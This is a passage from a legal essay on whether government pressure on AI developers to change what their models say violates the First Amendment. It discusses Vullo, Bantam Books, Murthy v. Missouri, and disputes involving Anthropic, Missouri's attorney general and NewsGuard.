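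This argument is persuasive for a value such as political freedom. But much fine-tuning teaches a model to write working code or follow formatting instructions, and it is hard to find an opinion in that. The brief also cites Claude's refusal to produce child exploitation material, but the law already forbids that material, so the refusal reveals little about what the company believes.

### Whether model weights are speech

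Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers (up to trillions of them) that determine how it responds. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models but not the weights. They wrote for policymakers who want to restrict the release of dangerous models, which would be easier if weights were unprotected.

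The conclusion about algorithms is sound because people write them in programming languages such as Python, engineers discuss them, and graduate students learn them, which is close to the situation in *Junger*. Mark and Scher add that a company's own algorithms may raise different issues from an academic's because they are commercial property.

Their reasoning about weights is weaker. They point out that nobody can discuss trillions of parameters the way cryptographers discussed Snuffle, that people do not use weights to express ideas to one another, and that weights are instructions to a machine. They therefore compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect.

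The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether object code is speech. In a footnote, the judges explained that Snuffle did not involve any object code and that nobody had given them evidence of how cryptographers use it to express ideas. Mark and Scher also say that the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could consider it, but the Ninth Circuit withdrew its own opinion. The judges in *Corley* said that how easily people can understand a work is irrelevant to whether it is speech. The unreadability of weights is therefore weaker support than it seems for the view that they are not speech.

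The better argument against protecting model weights as speech is that people do not communicate with each other in weights, whereas *Bernstein* and *Junger* both relied on the fact that programmers communicate in source code. Still, researchers who release a model's weights let others check their research, and the Ninth Circuit noted that one advantage of source code for cryptographers was that reviewers could compile and test it. If such researchers testified, a court might protect the release of weights for study and still let the government restrict them because of what they can do. Mark and Scher are probably right that weights have the weakest claim to protection of anything a developer makes, but the cases do not settle the question.

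Whether model weights count as protected speech matters a great deal for export controls and for bans on publishing models, but less for pressure over content. Officials ask for a model that is friendlier to the administration or quieter about some subject, and the weights change only as a result. Under *Corley*, the government's reason for a restriction largely determines how strictly a court reviews it, and here the reason is what the model tells people.

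### Usage policies and refusing to sell

A company is clearly free to publish and defend a usage policy, but it is harder to say whether enforcing that policy on customers is also speech. In the complaint reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, Anthropic says its policy has always conveyed its view that customers should not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

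Many refusals to do business convey a view, but the Supreme Court does not treat them all as speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), a case about law schools and military recruiters, it reasoned that turning recruiters away sends a message only because the school explains why, and that the explanation is separate speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) similarly argues that punishing a company for refusing to be complicit in something is not automatically punishing it for speech, but finds evidence that officials also objected to what Anthropic had expressed.

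Anthropic's terms also vary by customer. It built a version of its model, Claude Gov, for national security agencies and relaxed some of its civilian restrictions, but kept the two that led to the dispute. FIRE et al. say the relaxed terms still reflect the company's values, which is probably true. But terms that a company adjusts for each class of customer look like conditions of sale, even if the company has moral reasons for them. The text of a usage policy has about as strong a claim to protection as speech as a model specification does, but enforcement of the policy has a much weaker claim.

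### Whether forced retraining compels speech

The broadest argument for developers is that forcing a company to retrain its model amounts to forcing it to speak. FIRE et al. made this argument to Judge Rita Lin, who heard the parties' motions on July 30 (Parloff, 2026). The Pentagon had demanded the freedom to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The groups reason that people at Anthropic chose the data and principles that shape Claude, and that Claude's outputs change whenever those choices change. They argue that a government that forces such changes is therefore forcing the company to express ideas it rejects, which *Barnette*, the flag-salute case, forbids. They conclude that the government cannot make a developer remove its safeguards, just as it cannot tell newspapers what to print.

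EFF described the demand as coercing a private company into rewriting its code for the government's purposes. Miers likewise saw it as an attempt to impose editorial decisions that suit the administration. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar whom FIRE et al. cite, wrote more tentatively that a requirement to train models on particular constitutional principles "could be viewed as a form of compelled speech".

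The argument fits a demand that Claude become more "patriotic", the word Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used, but it fits the brief's main illustration badly. In that illustration, the Pentagon has Claude read intelligence, pick targets, choose weapons and launch strikes with no human involved. There may be excellent reasons to refuse this, but launching a missile doesn't communicate a message to anyone. If the signals that customers obeyed mechanically in *Vartuli* were not speech, the output of a system that fires without anyone reading it is even less likely to count as speech.

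The groups' other illustration is better: a safeguard that might stop officials from using Claude to search social media for critics of the government and identify the anonymous ones. In that use, the model would report to an analyst who reads and judges its findings. Oddly, the groups describe removing this safeguard as compelled silence, although the safeguard keeps the model silent. They are also right that the Supreme Court declined to relax its test for national security in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), but the government won that case.

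Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued the other side in the debate that Brown describes. He accepts that the First Amendment will often protect AI output for the sake of people who want to read it. But he argues that if the First Amendment covered everything an AI does, the government could not regulate what will become large parts of the economy. He sees what a model does inside a military system as mainly conduct, and he thinks the government must be free to reject a tool because it dislikes the output.

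On this view, a safeguard is a product feature, like a speed limiter on a truck. A buyer can ask for a truck without one, and a regulator can require one on every truck. The comparison works for a control that stops a model from operating weapons. It works much less well for training that stops a model from endorsing candidates, and calling the model a product does not help, since books and video games are also products and are still protected speech. The government's freedom to reject a tool also does not give it the power to make the developer rebuild that tool for everyone. If the Pentagon wanted changes only to its own copy of Claude, the public version would stay the same, and Anthropic would have a weak claim that the government had compelled its speech.

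Rozenshtein is more persuasive about weapons, and FIRE et al. about values. "Safeguard" covers too many things to be a useful legal category. Developers would do better to claim speech protection for the safeguards that govern what a model tells people, and to defend the rest on other grounds, including their clear right to criticize the government's plans in public.

### A changed sentence and a quiet retraining

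Suppose a developer's published specification includes the sentence "When a user asks how well a public official has done the job, give an honest assessment." The chief of staff who disliked the chatbot's answer about the flood asks the company to replace that sentence with "decline to assess officials who are still in office", and mentions again that the attorney general has been taking an interest in the company.

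The company's claim does not depend on whether a chatbot's output is speech. The chief of staff wants a private organization to withdraw one published opinion and publish another, and even scholars who think a model's output is not speech could agree that this violates the First Amendment. Anybody can see the change by comparing the old version with the new one. The company could satisfy the request by editing the document and leaving the model alone, but that would not help the governor.

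Now suppose the chief of staff asks the company to keep the sentence but fine-tune the model on a few thousand examples in which it politely declines to assess sitting officials. Residents who ask about the flood get the same evasive reply, but no published text has changed. Nobody outside the company will read the examples, and the lasting change is to the weights, which are not speech on Mark and Scher's account. A court that looked only at what was altered might conclude that the official had asked for an engineering adjustment.

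The legal answer should be the same for both requests. Both times, the chief of staff wants to keep residents from reading criticism of the governor, a reason that concerns what the model conveys. The effect on residents is also the same. The request for fine-tuning is arguably worse, because the model would no longer follow its specification, and users who read the specification would have no reason to suspect interference. A rule that gave officials more power when they put less in writing would also encourage the pressure that is hardest to detect.

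For now, courts might still treat the two claims differently. The claim about the sentence should succeed in almost any court, but the claim about fine-tuning would succeed only if the court accepted that the answers or the choices behind them are expression, or that residents have a right to receive the answers. A developer that wants protection therefore has a practical reason to write down its value choices, publish them and train from the published text, as Anthropic says it does. An official who wants different behavior then has to ask the company to change the text or depart from it, and either request is easier to explain to a judge than a change in the weights.

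When the government's concern is what a model helps people do, a developer should have a stronger speech claim over its own published wording than over the model's behavior. For example, a state health official might ask a developer to stop its model from giving out recipes for nerve agents. The state probably could not make the company publish a commitment to chemical safety, but it might well be able to require the model to refuse to give out the recipes.

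## When official persuasion becomes unlawful coercion

In each version of the flood example, the governor's chief of staff mentions that the attorney general has been taking an interest in the company. If that remark is a threat, the call probably violates the First Amendment; otherwise, it is only a request, which officials may make. American courts have distinguished threats from requests since 1963, when the Supreme Court ruled on a Rhode Island commission that wanted certain books and magazines withdrawn from sale.

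### A commission that could not ban anything

Rhode Island legislators created the Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth in 1956. Its chairman, Joseph Sullivan, owned a hardware store, and its other members included a priest, a rabbi and a retired librarian, according to Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago*. The commission notified distributors when a majority of its members found a publication "completely objectionable" for people under 18. In 1957 it listed 50 magazines and four books, including the bestselling novel *Peyton Place*.

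The commission had no power to ban or seize anything. It could recommend prosecutions, but the state attorney general was free to ignore its recommendations. Still, its early letters told distributors that police chiefs had received the list of magazines with an "order" that nobody sell them to minors. The commission later softened its notices, writing that cooperation would remove the need to recommend prosecution. A police officer visited afterward to see what the distributor had done, and the distributor stopped circulating the listed titles.

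Bantam Books and three other publishers sued. Rhode Island's highest court sided with the commission, reasoning that the distributor had been "free to disregard" the request. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Justice William Brennan wrote that the distributor had not complied voluntarily, because people do not lightly ignore public officers' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. Rhode Island's attorney general had conceded that several of the listed books were not legally obscene. The commission had therefore used letters to suppress books that the state could not have banned, and no judge had reviewed its choices.

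### The regulator and the gun lobby

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The NRA offered its members insurance policies underwritten by companies such as Chubb and Lloyd's of London. One policy, Carry Guard, covered intentional crimes committed with a gun. New York law does not allow such coverage, and Vullo began investigating the policy in 2017.

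In February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. According to the NRA's complaint, Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, met Lloyd's executives later that month and raised technical violations across the insurance market that were unrelated to the NRA. She allegedly told them that her department would be less interested in those violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's allegedly agreed. In April, she sent letters urging all the banks and insurers she regulated to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA and similar groups. Lloyd's, Chubb and Lockton, which administered NRA-endorsed policies, later paid fines totaling $13.3 million and agreed not to provide any NRA-endorsed insurance, even lawful policies.

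The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Second Circuit's view that the letters were ordinary government speech and the meeting was ordinary enforcement. It held that a plaintiff must allege conduct that a reasonable person, knowing the context, could take as a threat to use government power in order to punish or suppress speech, and that the NRA had done so. Because the case had not reached trial, the Court assumed the allegations were true and did not decide what Vullo had actually said. It left the Second Circuit free to reconsider whether she was immune from damages, and that court dismissed the suit in 2025, according to the references in Wikipedia's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

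Vullo's lawyers raised several defenses that an official who presses an AI developer might also raise. They argued that she had only offered leniency, but the Court answered that an offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. They argued that the NRA's insurance was illegal, and the Court said she could pursue the violations but not in order to punish the NRA's advocacy. They also argued that she had regulated business relationships, not speech. The Court responded by citing a case in which a sheriff pressed credit card companies to drop a website, a tactic the judges in that case compared to "killing a person by cutting off his oxygen supply".

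Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but cautioned that coercion alone doesn't violate the First Amendment, since governments coerce people whenever they enforce a law. A court must still identify the speech right that the coercion infringed. In a case about a chatbot, that leads back to the dispute over whether its answers are protected.

AI cases differ from *Vullo* in who is pressured and who is speaking. In *Vullo*, officials pressured insurers, which were intermediaries with little interest in gun advocacy, and the NRA sued as the speaker. An AI developer can be both the target of the pressure and the speaker, while its users, who lose access to the answers, are in a position more like the NRA's.

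### How courts recognize a threat

Courts usually consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The Supreme Court approved these factors as a guide but said others could matter too.

An official's wording matters, but it is not decisive. When Thomas Dart, the sheriff in the credit card case, wrote to Visa and Mastercard about the website Backpage, he told them to "cease and desist" and asked for the name of an employee he could work with. The judges took this as a promise to pester the companies. By contrast, a New York City official asked department stores in 1980 to stop selling a board game that mocked welfare recipients, and said that doing so would be "a genuine public service". The Second Circuit considered this a sincere plea. But polite wording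 did not protect Vullo, because the justices read her letters together with what she had allegedly told Lloyd's in private.

Similar letters often have different effects because their senders have different powers. The official who objected to the board game ran the city's welfare agency and had no authority over shops. Volokh wonders how the same letter would have looked coming from a sheriff. But a letter can be coercive even if the official who sends it doesn't directly regulate the recipient. In *Okwedy v. Molinari* (2003), the president of Staten Island asked a billboard company to discuss an anti-gay message with his legal counsel, and noted that the company earned "substantial economic benefits" from its billboards on the island. He had no direct control over billboards, but the Second Circuit held that a jury could find an implicit threat.

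The recipient's reaction is evidence of how a reasonable person would have understood the message. Lockton's chairman allegedly told the NRA that his company was cutting ties to avoid losing its license. After Brendan Carr's remark about doing things the easy way or the hard way, ABC and its affiliates promptly suspended the comedian Carr had complained about, according to Reason. But the standard is objective, so a harmless request doesn't become a threat because an unusually nervous company reads it as one. This evidence will often be missing in AI cases, because a developer that quietly retrains a model leaves no public reaction.

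Officials can mention consequences without making an explicit threat. Jen Psaki, President Biden's press secretary, said that the president supported a "robust antitrust program" right after saying that social media companies should stop amplifying misinformation. Challengers tend to lose when officials mention no consequences and have no power to impose any. In 1986 a federal commission on pornography wrote to companies such as 7-Eleven that a witness had accused them of selling pornography, and invited them to respond. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit found no violation in *Penthouse v. Meese* (1991), because the commission was only advisory and had not hinted at prosecution.

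No single factor decides a case. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately in *Vullo* to warn that the Second Circuit had erred partly by examining the allegations piece by piece. Taken as a whole, the chief of staff's call about the flood looks coercive even if the caller was friendly. The caller's likeliest reason for mentioning the attorney general's interest in the company is to worry the company, since that interest has no bearing on whether the chatbot was right about the flood. It would not matter much that in most states the attorney general is elected separately and does not take orders from the governor.

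### What officials may still say

An official may criticize a company harshly, give it information and try to change its mind. The governor could hold a press conference to call the chatbot's answer a disgrace, and the governor's staff could send the developer the state's rescue records and ask it to correct a mistake. In *Vullo*, the justices said that voters are the main check on what the government says but a poor check on threats an official makes in private.

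Officials have wide freedom here partly because their information can help the company. A developer whose model gives the wrong date for a tax deadline would probably be grateful for a correction, just as the editors in Volokh's example might welcome a warning about intelligence sources.

Officials who worry about sounding threatening can say that nothing will happen if the company refuses, but this promise helps only if it covers the officials the company fears. When the federal cybersecurity agency CISA sent social media companies reports of false posts, it promised that it would take no action itself against the companies. Volokh thinks this did little good, because CISA had no regulatory power over the companies and they were probably worried about other agencies.

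Volokh also suggests that persuasion might become unlawful without any threat if officials make it systematic. He compares this to the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. If you search your roommate's papers on your own initiative and give them to the police, nobody has violated it, but if the police asked you to do it, the search may count as theirs. The Fifth Circuit reasoned similarly in 2023. It held that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had not coerced platforms to remove posts but had unlawfully encouraged them to by becoming closely involved in their daily moderation. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and Volokh admits that his analogies are imperfect. If courts accepted the idea, a health agency that met a developer every month to review its model's answers about vaccines might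 be acting unlawfully, whereas an agency that sent one correction would not.

### Missouri's letters about a ranking

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He said their chatbots had put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Bailey relied on his power to enforce the state's consumer protection law, which forbids deceptive business practices. He argued that the companies tell the public their chatbots report facts from the web without distortion or bias, and that the rankings showed this to be untrue.

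He asked for "all documents" about suppressing or down-ranking any input to produce a "deliberately curated response". Platformer observed that the request could cover practically all the paperwork from training a language model. That reading is fair because developers fine-tune models largely by making some responses less likely than others.

Most of the four factors point to a threat. Bailey could investigate and sue the companies, he accused them of conduct that may be illegal, and he demanded records on official letterhead. It is less clear how the companies took the letters, since OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or did not respond. But a reasonable company would have understood that refusing might lead to a lawsuit.

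The harder issue is whether Bailey was trying to suppress speech or to stop deceptive marketing. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising. If a company promised customers a neutral chatbot and secretly trained it to disparage one politician, a state could reasonably investigate, and internal documents would be the best evidence. Investigators also don't need proof before asking questions. This is the best defense of the letters, and it would be somewhat persuasive if Bailey had found a specific promise a company had broken.

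However, the ranking is poor evidence of a broken promise. No agreed measure of presidential antisemitism exists, so a model can't get the order wrong in the way it can get a date wrong. In March 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed a similar complaint, a defamation suit by the website Consortium News over its low score from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the judge treated the ratings as protected editorial opinion.

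Bailey's press release also counts against him, because it called for resistance to a "new wave of censorship targeted at our President". A company that had exaggerated in its advertising could satisfy a consumer protection official by changing the advertisement and leaving the model alone. It is hard to believe that this would have satisfied Bailey, who was complaining about where the chatbots had ranked Trump. His choice of targets suggests the same motive. That month Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had been calling itself "MechaHitler", and Platformer noted that Bailey, who said he was fighting antisemitism, had not written to xAI.

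Genevieve Lakier told Platformer that the power to enforce consumer protection law does not allow an attorney general to threaten an investigation to change how products describe President Trump. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School called the fraud theory "performatively ridiculous". Under *Vullo* they are almost certainly right, if the ranking is protected speech or users have a right to receive it. Bailey almost certainly knew the rule. Kazaryan and Haek, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, pointed out that his name tops a 2023 complaint accusing the Biden administration of censoring social media through "threats of adverse government action".

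Douek also explained why an official might send a letter that would fail in court. The documents may include emails in which employees mock conservatives, and officials can publish those to shame a company into changing its policies. She added that the legal rule makes little difference if companies would rather appease officials than resist them. Bailey left for a senior post at the FBI that September, and no lawsuit over the rankings had become public by then. The letters may still have had an effect, since any of the four companies could have adjusted its model without telling anyone.

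### A false accusation from Gemma

Senator Blackburn's complaint that autumn about Google's model Gemma differs because the disputed answer was false. In her letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, she wrote that the model had been asked whether anyone had accused her of rape. It replied with an invented story about a state trooper and her 1987 campaign for the Tennessee senate. No such accusation existed, and she did not run for that office until 1998.

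Defamatory falsehoods get little constitutional protection, but Blackburn would still have difficulty winning a lawsuit. As a public figure, she would have to show that Google knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, and Google probably had no idea that Gemma would write it. Her letter put the company on notice. Any private citizen in her position might have sent a similar letter through a lawyer, and the law could require a company to stop spreading a defamatory falsehood.

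Blackburn also had less power over Google than Bailey did. A senator can call hearings and propose bills but can't sue a company on the government's behalf or fine it. The Ninth Circuit relied partly on this limit in *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), a case about Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to Amazon criticizing its promotion of a book about COVID-19. The judges saw her letter as an attempt to persuade, but added that a lack of direct authority does not by itself rule out coercion.

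But her letter went beyond a defamation claim. It also repeated her charge of political bias and asked Google to shut the model down until the company could control it. Removing a whole model also removes its lawful answers, much as the Rhode Island commission's lists included books that were not obscene. That part of the letter would deserve suspicion if it had come from Bailey, who had the power to sue, but it was probably lawful criticism coming from a single senator.

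### When the investigation is the penalty

An official who can demand documents may be able to punish a company without winning a case. NewsGuard, whose ratings advertisers use to decide where to place their ads, argues that the FTC did this to it. Some conservative outlets with low scores, notably Newsmax, had complained for years that the ratings were biased. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who would soon become the agency's chairman, accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative media. In May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena.

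The FTC's demand had 31 parts and went back to NewsGuard's founding in 2018. NewsGuard says the demand essentially called for every document the company had created or received, including reporters' notes. The company handed over 41,183 pages and met with FTC staff at least ten times. It also told the FTC that its legal costs had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

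The FTC also imposed restrictions on NewsGuard's customers. It approved the merger of two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, on the condition that the combined company not direct advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. After Newsmax and others commented on the draft, the FTC defined those viewpoints to include opinions on "the veracity of news reporting" and on "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", terms that describe what NewsGuard sells. The method resembles Vullo's alleged approach to insurers, except that the FTC put its condition in a public order.

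NewsGuard sued in February 2026. The following month, the FTC refused to withdraw its demand, and Ferguson explained why in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He wrote that NewsGuard was one of many recipients in an antitrust investigation of advertising boycotts, and that the other recipients had not engaged in the same speech. He also argued that the demand was no broader than usual, that legal costs are part of any investigation, and that NewsGuard had not changed anything it published. He doubted that a "retaliatory investigation" can violate the First Amendment, since the Supreme Court has never decided whether it can and several appeals courts have suggested that it cannot. He added that the FTC cannot enforce a demand without going to court.

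Ferguson's argument about the other recipients is serious, because it suggests that the FTC would have written to NewsGuard whatever it thought of the ratings. But some of those recipients were organizations that he considered censors of conservative speech, so the number of letters does not prove that the motive was neutral. His point about enforcement is weaker, because a company that receives a demand has to hire lawyers and search its files long before any judge sees it, and may change its work to avoid another.

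Judges in Washington have taken claims like NewsGuard's seriously. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked a similar FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that had reported on advertisements appearing beside antisemitic posts on X. She found that "retaliatory animus" was likely, according to MediaPost's *FTC Media Matters Probe Likely Violates 1st Amendment, Judge Says*. An appeals panel voted two to one to leave her order in place, but the majority stressed the case's "unique" facts, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*. In May 2026 another judge halted FTC investigations of two medical groups that support gender-affirming care, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026).

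NewsGuard has done less well so far. In April 2026 the FTC dropped its demand, saying it no longer needed the records after settling with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. R Street, a free-market think tank, celebrated the withdrawal in *A First Amendment Win*. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had widened the campaign against it by extending the Omnicom terms to three more potential customers. NewsGuard's view is more convincing, because a ratings company can survive an expensive subpoena more easily than the loss of its largest buyers.

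Judge Dabney Friedrich denied NewsGuard's request for an injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard appealed, arguing that the cost of the FTC's investigation itself restricts its speech, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). At the appeal hearing, the judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

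AI developers already receive broad demands for records. In March 2025 Representative Jim Jordan asked 16 technology companies for records to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their AI products. Legal bills are a greater threat to small developers, because Google can absorb bills that would cripple a company of NewsGuard's size. A large developer has to fear the disclosure of its training methods and its employees' private messages. Either kind of company might limit what its AI says about the president to avoid these risks.

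### Is the test too vague?

Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn't Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* criticizes *Vullo* for leaving officials and companies to guess where persuasion ends. The case is good evidence for this complaint, since the Second Circuit and the Supreme Court applied the same four factors to the same allegations and reached opposite conclusions. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have found the line hard to draw and often have to consider all the circumstances. Volokh, who helped win the case, calls the line "often hazy".

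This uncertainty causes problems for both officials and developers. A careful health official may decide not to tell a developer that its model is recommending a dangerous dose, for fear of a lawsuit. An aggressive official may keep pushing until a court orders them to stop. Developers can't be sure they would win in court if they refused an official's request.

The best reply is that a precise rule would be easy to evade. If the law forbade only explicit threats, officials would learn to leave them out, as the Rhode Island commission did when it rewrote its notices. Courts also judge implied threats in other settings, including labor disputes, without a complete list of forbidden phrases. The test also gives clear answers in many cases. In April 2026 a federal judge in *Rosado v. Bondi* found that two former Trump administration officials had likely coerced Facebook into removing a group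 that shared sightings of immigration agents, and Apple into removing a similar app. The judge ordered the government not to apply "formal or informal" pressure on either company to keep suppressing the group or the app (Calvert 2026, *Will the First Amendment Affect the Midterms*).

Officials can also easily avoid coming close to coercion. The health official can send the correct dose in writing, leave out any mention of investigations, and say that the company will face no penalty for disagreeing. It is reasonable to expect this of people who hold power over the companies they write to. Volokh suggests that Congress could go further than the courts by requiring agencies to disclose such contacts and giving companies a way to report pressure.

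The critics are right about the cases in between, in which a powerful official makes a polite request, mentions nothing else, and the company complies. Under *Vullo*, a judge would have to look at the history between the official and the company to decide whether the request carried a threat. For AI developers, that history may include export orders and pending contracts that the official never needs to mention.

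## Who can sue over informal pressure, and what a court can order

A judge will examine the chief of staff's call about the flood only if somebody sues over it. In federal court that person must have standing, meaning an injury the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A threatened developer can usually show standing but rarely sues. Users who might want to sue seldom know that an official intervened.

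### Why the plaintiffs lost in *Murthy v. Missouri*

Missouri, Louisiana and several people whose posts social media companies had removed or restricted sued the Biden administration in 2022. They said officials had pressed the platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19, the 2020 election and a news story about Hunter Biden's laptop. Terry Doughty, a federal trial judge in Louisiana, largely agreed and ordered the officials to stop. The Fifth Circuit upheld much of his order.

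In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed, six to three, without deciding whether anyone had coerced the platforms. Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that a plaintiff had to connect a particular official to a particular platform and topic, and show that the pressure came before the platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on that topic. This was hard because the platforms had their own content rules and often applied them on their own judgment. Jill Hines, a health activist in Louisiana, came closest, but Facebook had begun restricting her pages before almost all of the White House and CDC contacts she relied on.

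The plaintiffs also wanted an order against future pressure, so they had to show that officials would probably pressure the platforms again. By 2024 most of the contacts had stopped. Barrett wrote that without continuing pressure, the platforms were free to keep enforcing their policies, "even those tainted by initial governmental coercion".

Lakier contrasts this with *Vullo*, decided less than a month earlier, under which a threat can be unlawful even if it fails. In her view, *Murthy* brought back the need to prove causation as a condition of getting into court. That is a fair description of the effect, though *Vullo* concerns whether the official broke the rule, while *Murthy* concerns whether the official hurt this plaintiff. An official can therefore clearly break the rule in a case where only the company that received the threat can sue.

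The plaintiffs also argued that they were harmed as readers, because they could no longer see what other people had posted. The majority called this theory startlingly broad and said a listener needs a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. Chatbot users would have to address that reasoning, since their best claim to protection is usually their right to receive the answers. Their connection is closer than that of someone scrolling through a feed, because they asked the question and the chatbot wrote the answer for them. But a court that sees no speaker behind a chatbot might say the user has no speaker to be connected to.

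### How the case ended

The Supreme Court ruled only on the preliminary order, so the lawsuit went back to Judge Doughty. In November 2024 he let the plaintiffs request government records that might prove their standing. The court put those requests on hold in February 2025, after President Trump took office and issued an order accusing the previous administration of censoring Americans through social media companies. The officials defending the case now worked for a president who agreed with the plaintiffs. Two of the original plaintiffs, Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, left the lawsuit because they had taken jobs in the health department they were suing.

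The two sides settled in March 2026, and Doughty accepted the agreement on March 25, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana lasts ten years and bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening social media companies to make them suppress protected speech. But it covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on five platforms (Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube). Only the parties can enforce it, and if an agency violates it, the judge can only order the agency to withdraw the offending statement and declare it void.

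The government did not admit the plaintiffs' allegations. As the researcher Renée DiResta stresses in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* (2026), the decree is a negotiated settlement, and no court found a censorship regime. So after four years of litigation, no court had given a final answer on whether the officials broke the law. The decree gives AI developers and their users nothing they could enforce.

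### What a chatbot's user would have to prove

If the developer yields to the chief of staff and fine-tunes its model to avoid judging sitting officials, a resident who asks about the flood gets a polite evasion. To sue the chief of staff under *Murthy*, the resident would need evidence on each of these points:

- The chatbot's answers changed. One transcript proves little, because a model can answer the same question differently twice, so the resident would need many dated answers from before and after the call.
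- The developer changed them on purpose. A new sentence in the model specification would show this, but fine-tuning leaves no public trace, and an update meant to make a model more cautious about medicine could also make it more cautious about governors.
- An official had already pressed this developer about this subject. The proof might come from a public records request, a leak or the official's own boasting.
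- The developer acted because of the pressure. Internal messages would be the best evidence. It would also help if the new behavior contradicted the developer's published specification, or if competitors that nobody had called left their models alone.
- A court order would help, either because the pressure is continuing or because the developer would restore the old answers once it stopped.

An outsider can collect the first kind of evidence and, with luck, the third. Most of the rest is in the developer's files. Plaintiffs usually get access to those files only after a judge refuses to dismiss the case, and a judge may dismiss it because the plaintiffs don't have the files. Lakier found that nearly all of the recent jawboning cases she lists were dismissed before the plaintiffs could obtain any documents. The NRA avoided this problem partly because a confidential source had told it about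 Vullo's meetings.

Officials sometimes supply the proof themselves. In *Rosado v. Bondi*, the case about the Facebook group that shared sightings of immigration agents, Attorney General Pam Bondi had announced that Facebook removed the group after her department contacted the company. Few officials who want a chatbot to describe the governor more favorably will announce that they contacted its developer. The effect may also be harder to notice, because the group's organizer knew that the group was gone, while a resident who gets a bland answer about flood relief may assume the model normally answers that way.

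### Why developers rarely sue

A developer would have a much easier time in court. Lakier argues that *Murthy* does not require the direct target of a threat to prove that the threat worked, because the injury is the attempted interference with the company's editorial choices. This argument assumes a court accepts that training a model involves editorial choices, but the developer would at least know who called, what the caller said and what its engineers did next.

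Companies that officials pressure have usually left the lawsuits to others. In the 1970s, the FCC's chairman pressed television networks to adopt a "family viewing" policy, and the writers' union sued. Likewise, Backpage and the NRA sued over officials' pressure on credit card companies and insurers, respectively, but the pressured companies did not. Lakier's explanation is that regulators can hold up mergers, open investigations and audit taxes, so a company often loses more by suing than by complying.

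AI has no outside speakers who could sue as the writers and the NRA did to defend their own speech, because nobody outside the developer wrote the chatbot's answer about the governor. If the developer keeps quiet, only users could sue, and they have the least evidence. Pressure to add speech creates the same difficulty. Lakier thinks officials may not coerce a company into either promoting or removing a message, but she expects that only the company could challenge forced promotion, since no speaker has lost anything. If the governor's office pressed the developer to have the chatbot praise the flood response, a resident who received that praise would struggle to identify an injury.

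Small developers are the least likely to sue because legal bills hurt them most. *Jawboning Little Tech*, by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, points out that startups also lack the staff time for a case. A large company can also take its complaint to the press, while reporters may not notice if a small one gives in or goes out of business. The firm has an interest in portraying startups as victims, but its point about cost is hard to dispute. Anthropic, a large, well-funded company, sued the government only after the government had moved to cut it off.

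### Injunctions, damages and immunity

A plaintiff who overcomes these obstacles can ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A court could order the chief of staff to stop threatening the company. It could not order the developer to bring back the old answers, because the developer is not the defendant and has its own right to decide what its model says. Injunctions are therefore a weak remedy for pressure that has already worked. A platform can restore a deleted post in seconds, but a developer that has moved on to a newer model would have to retrain that model, and may see no reason to.

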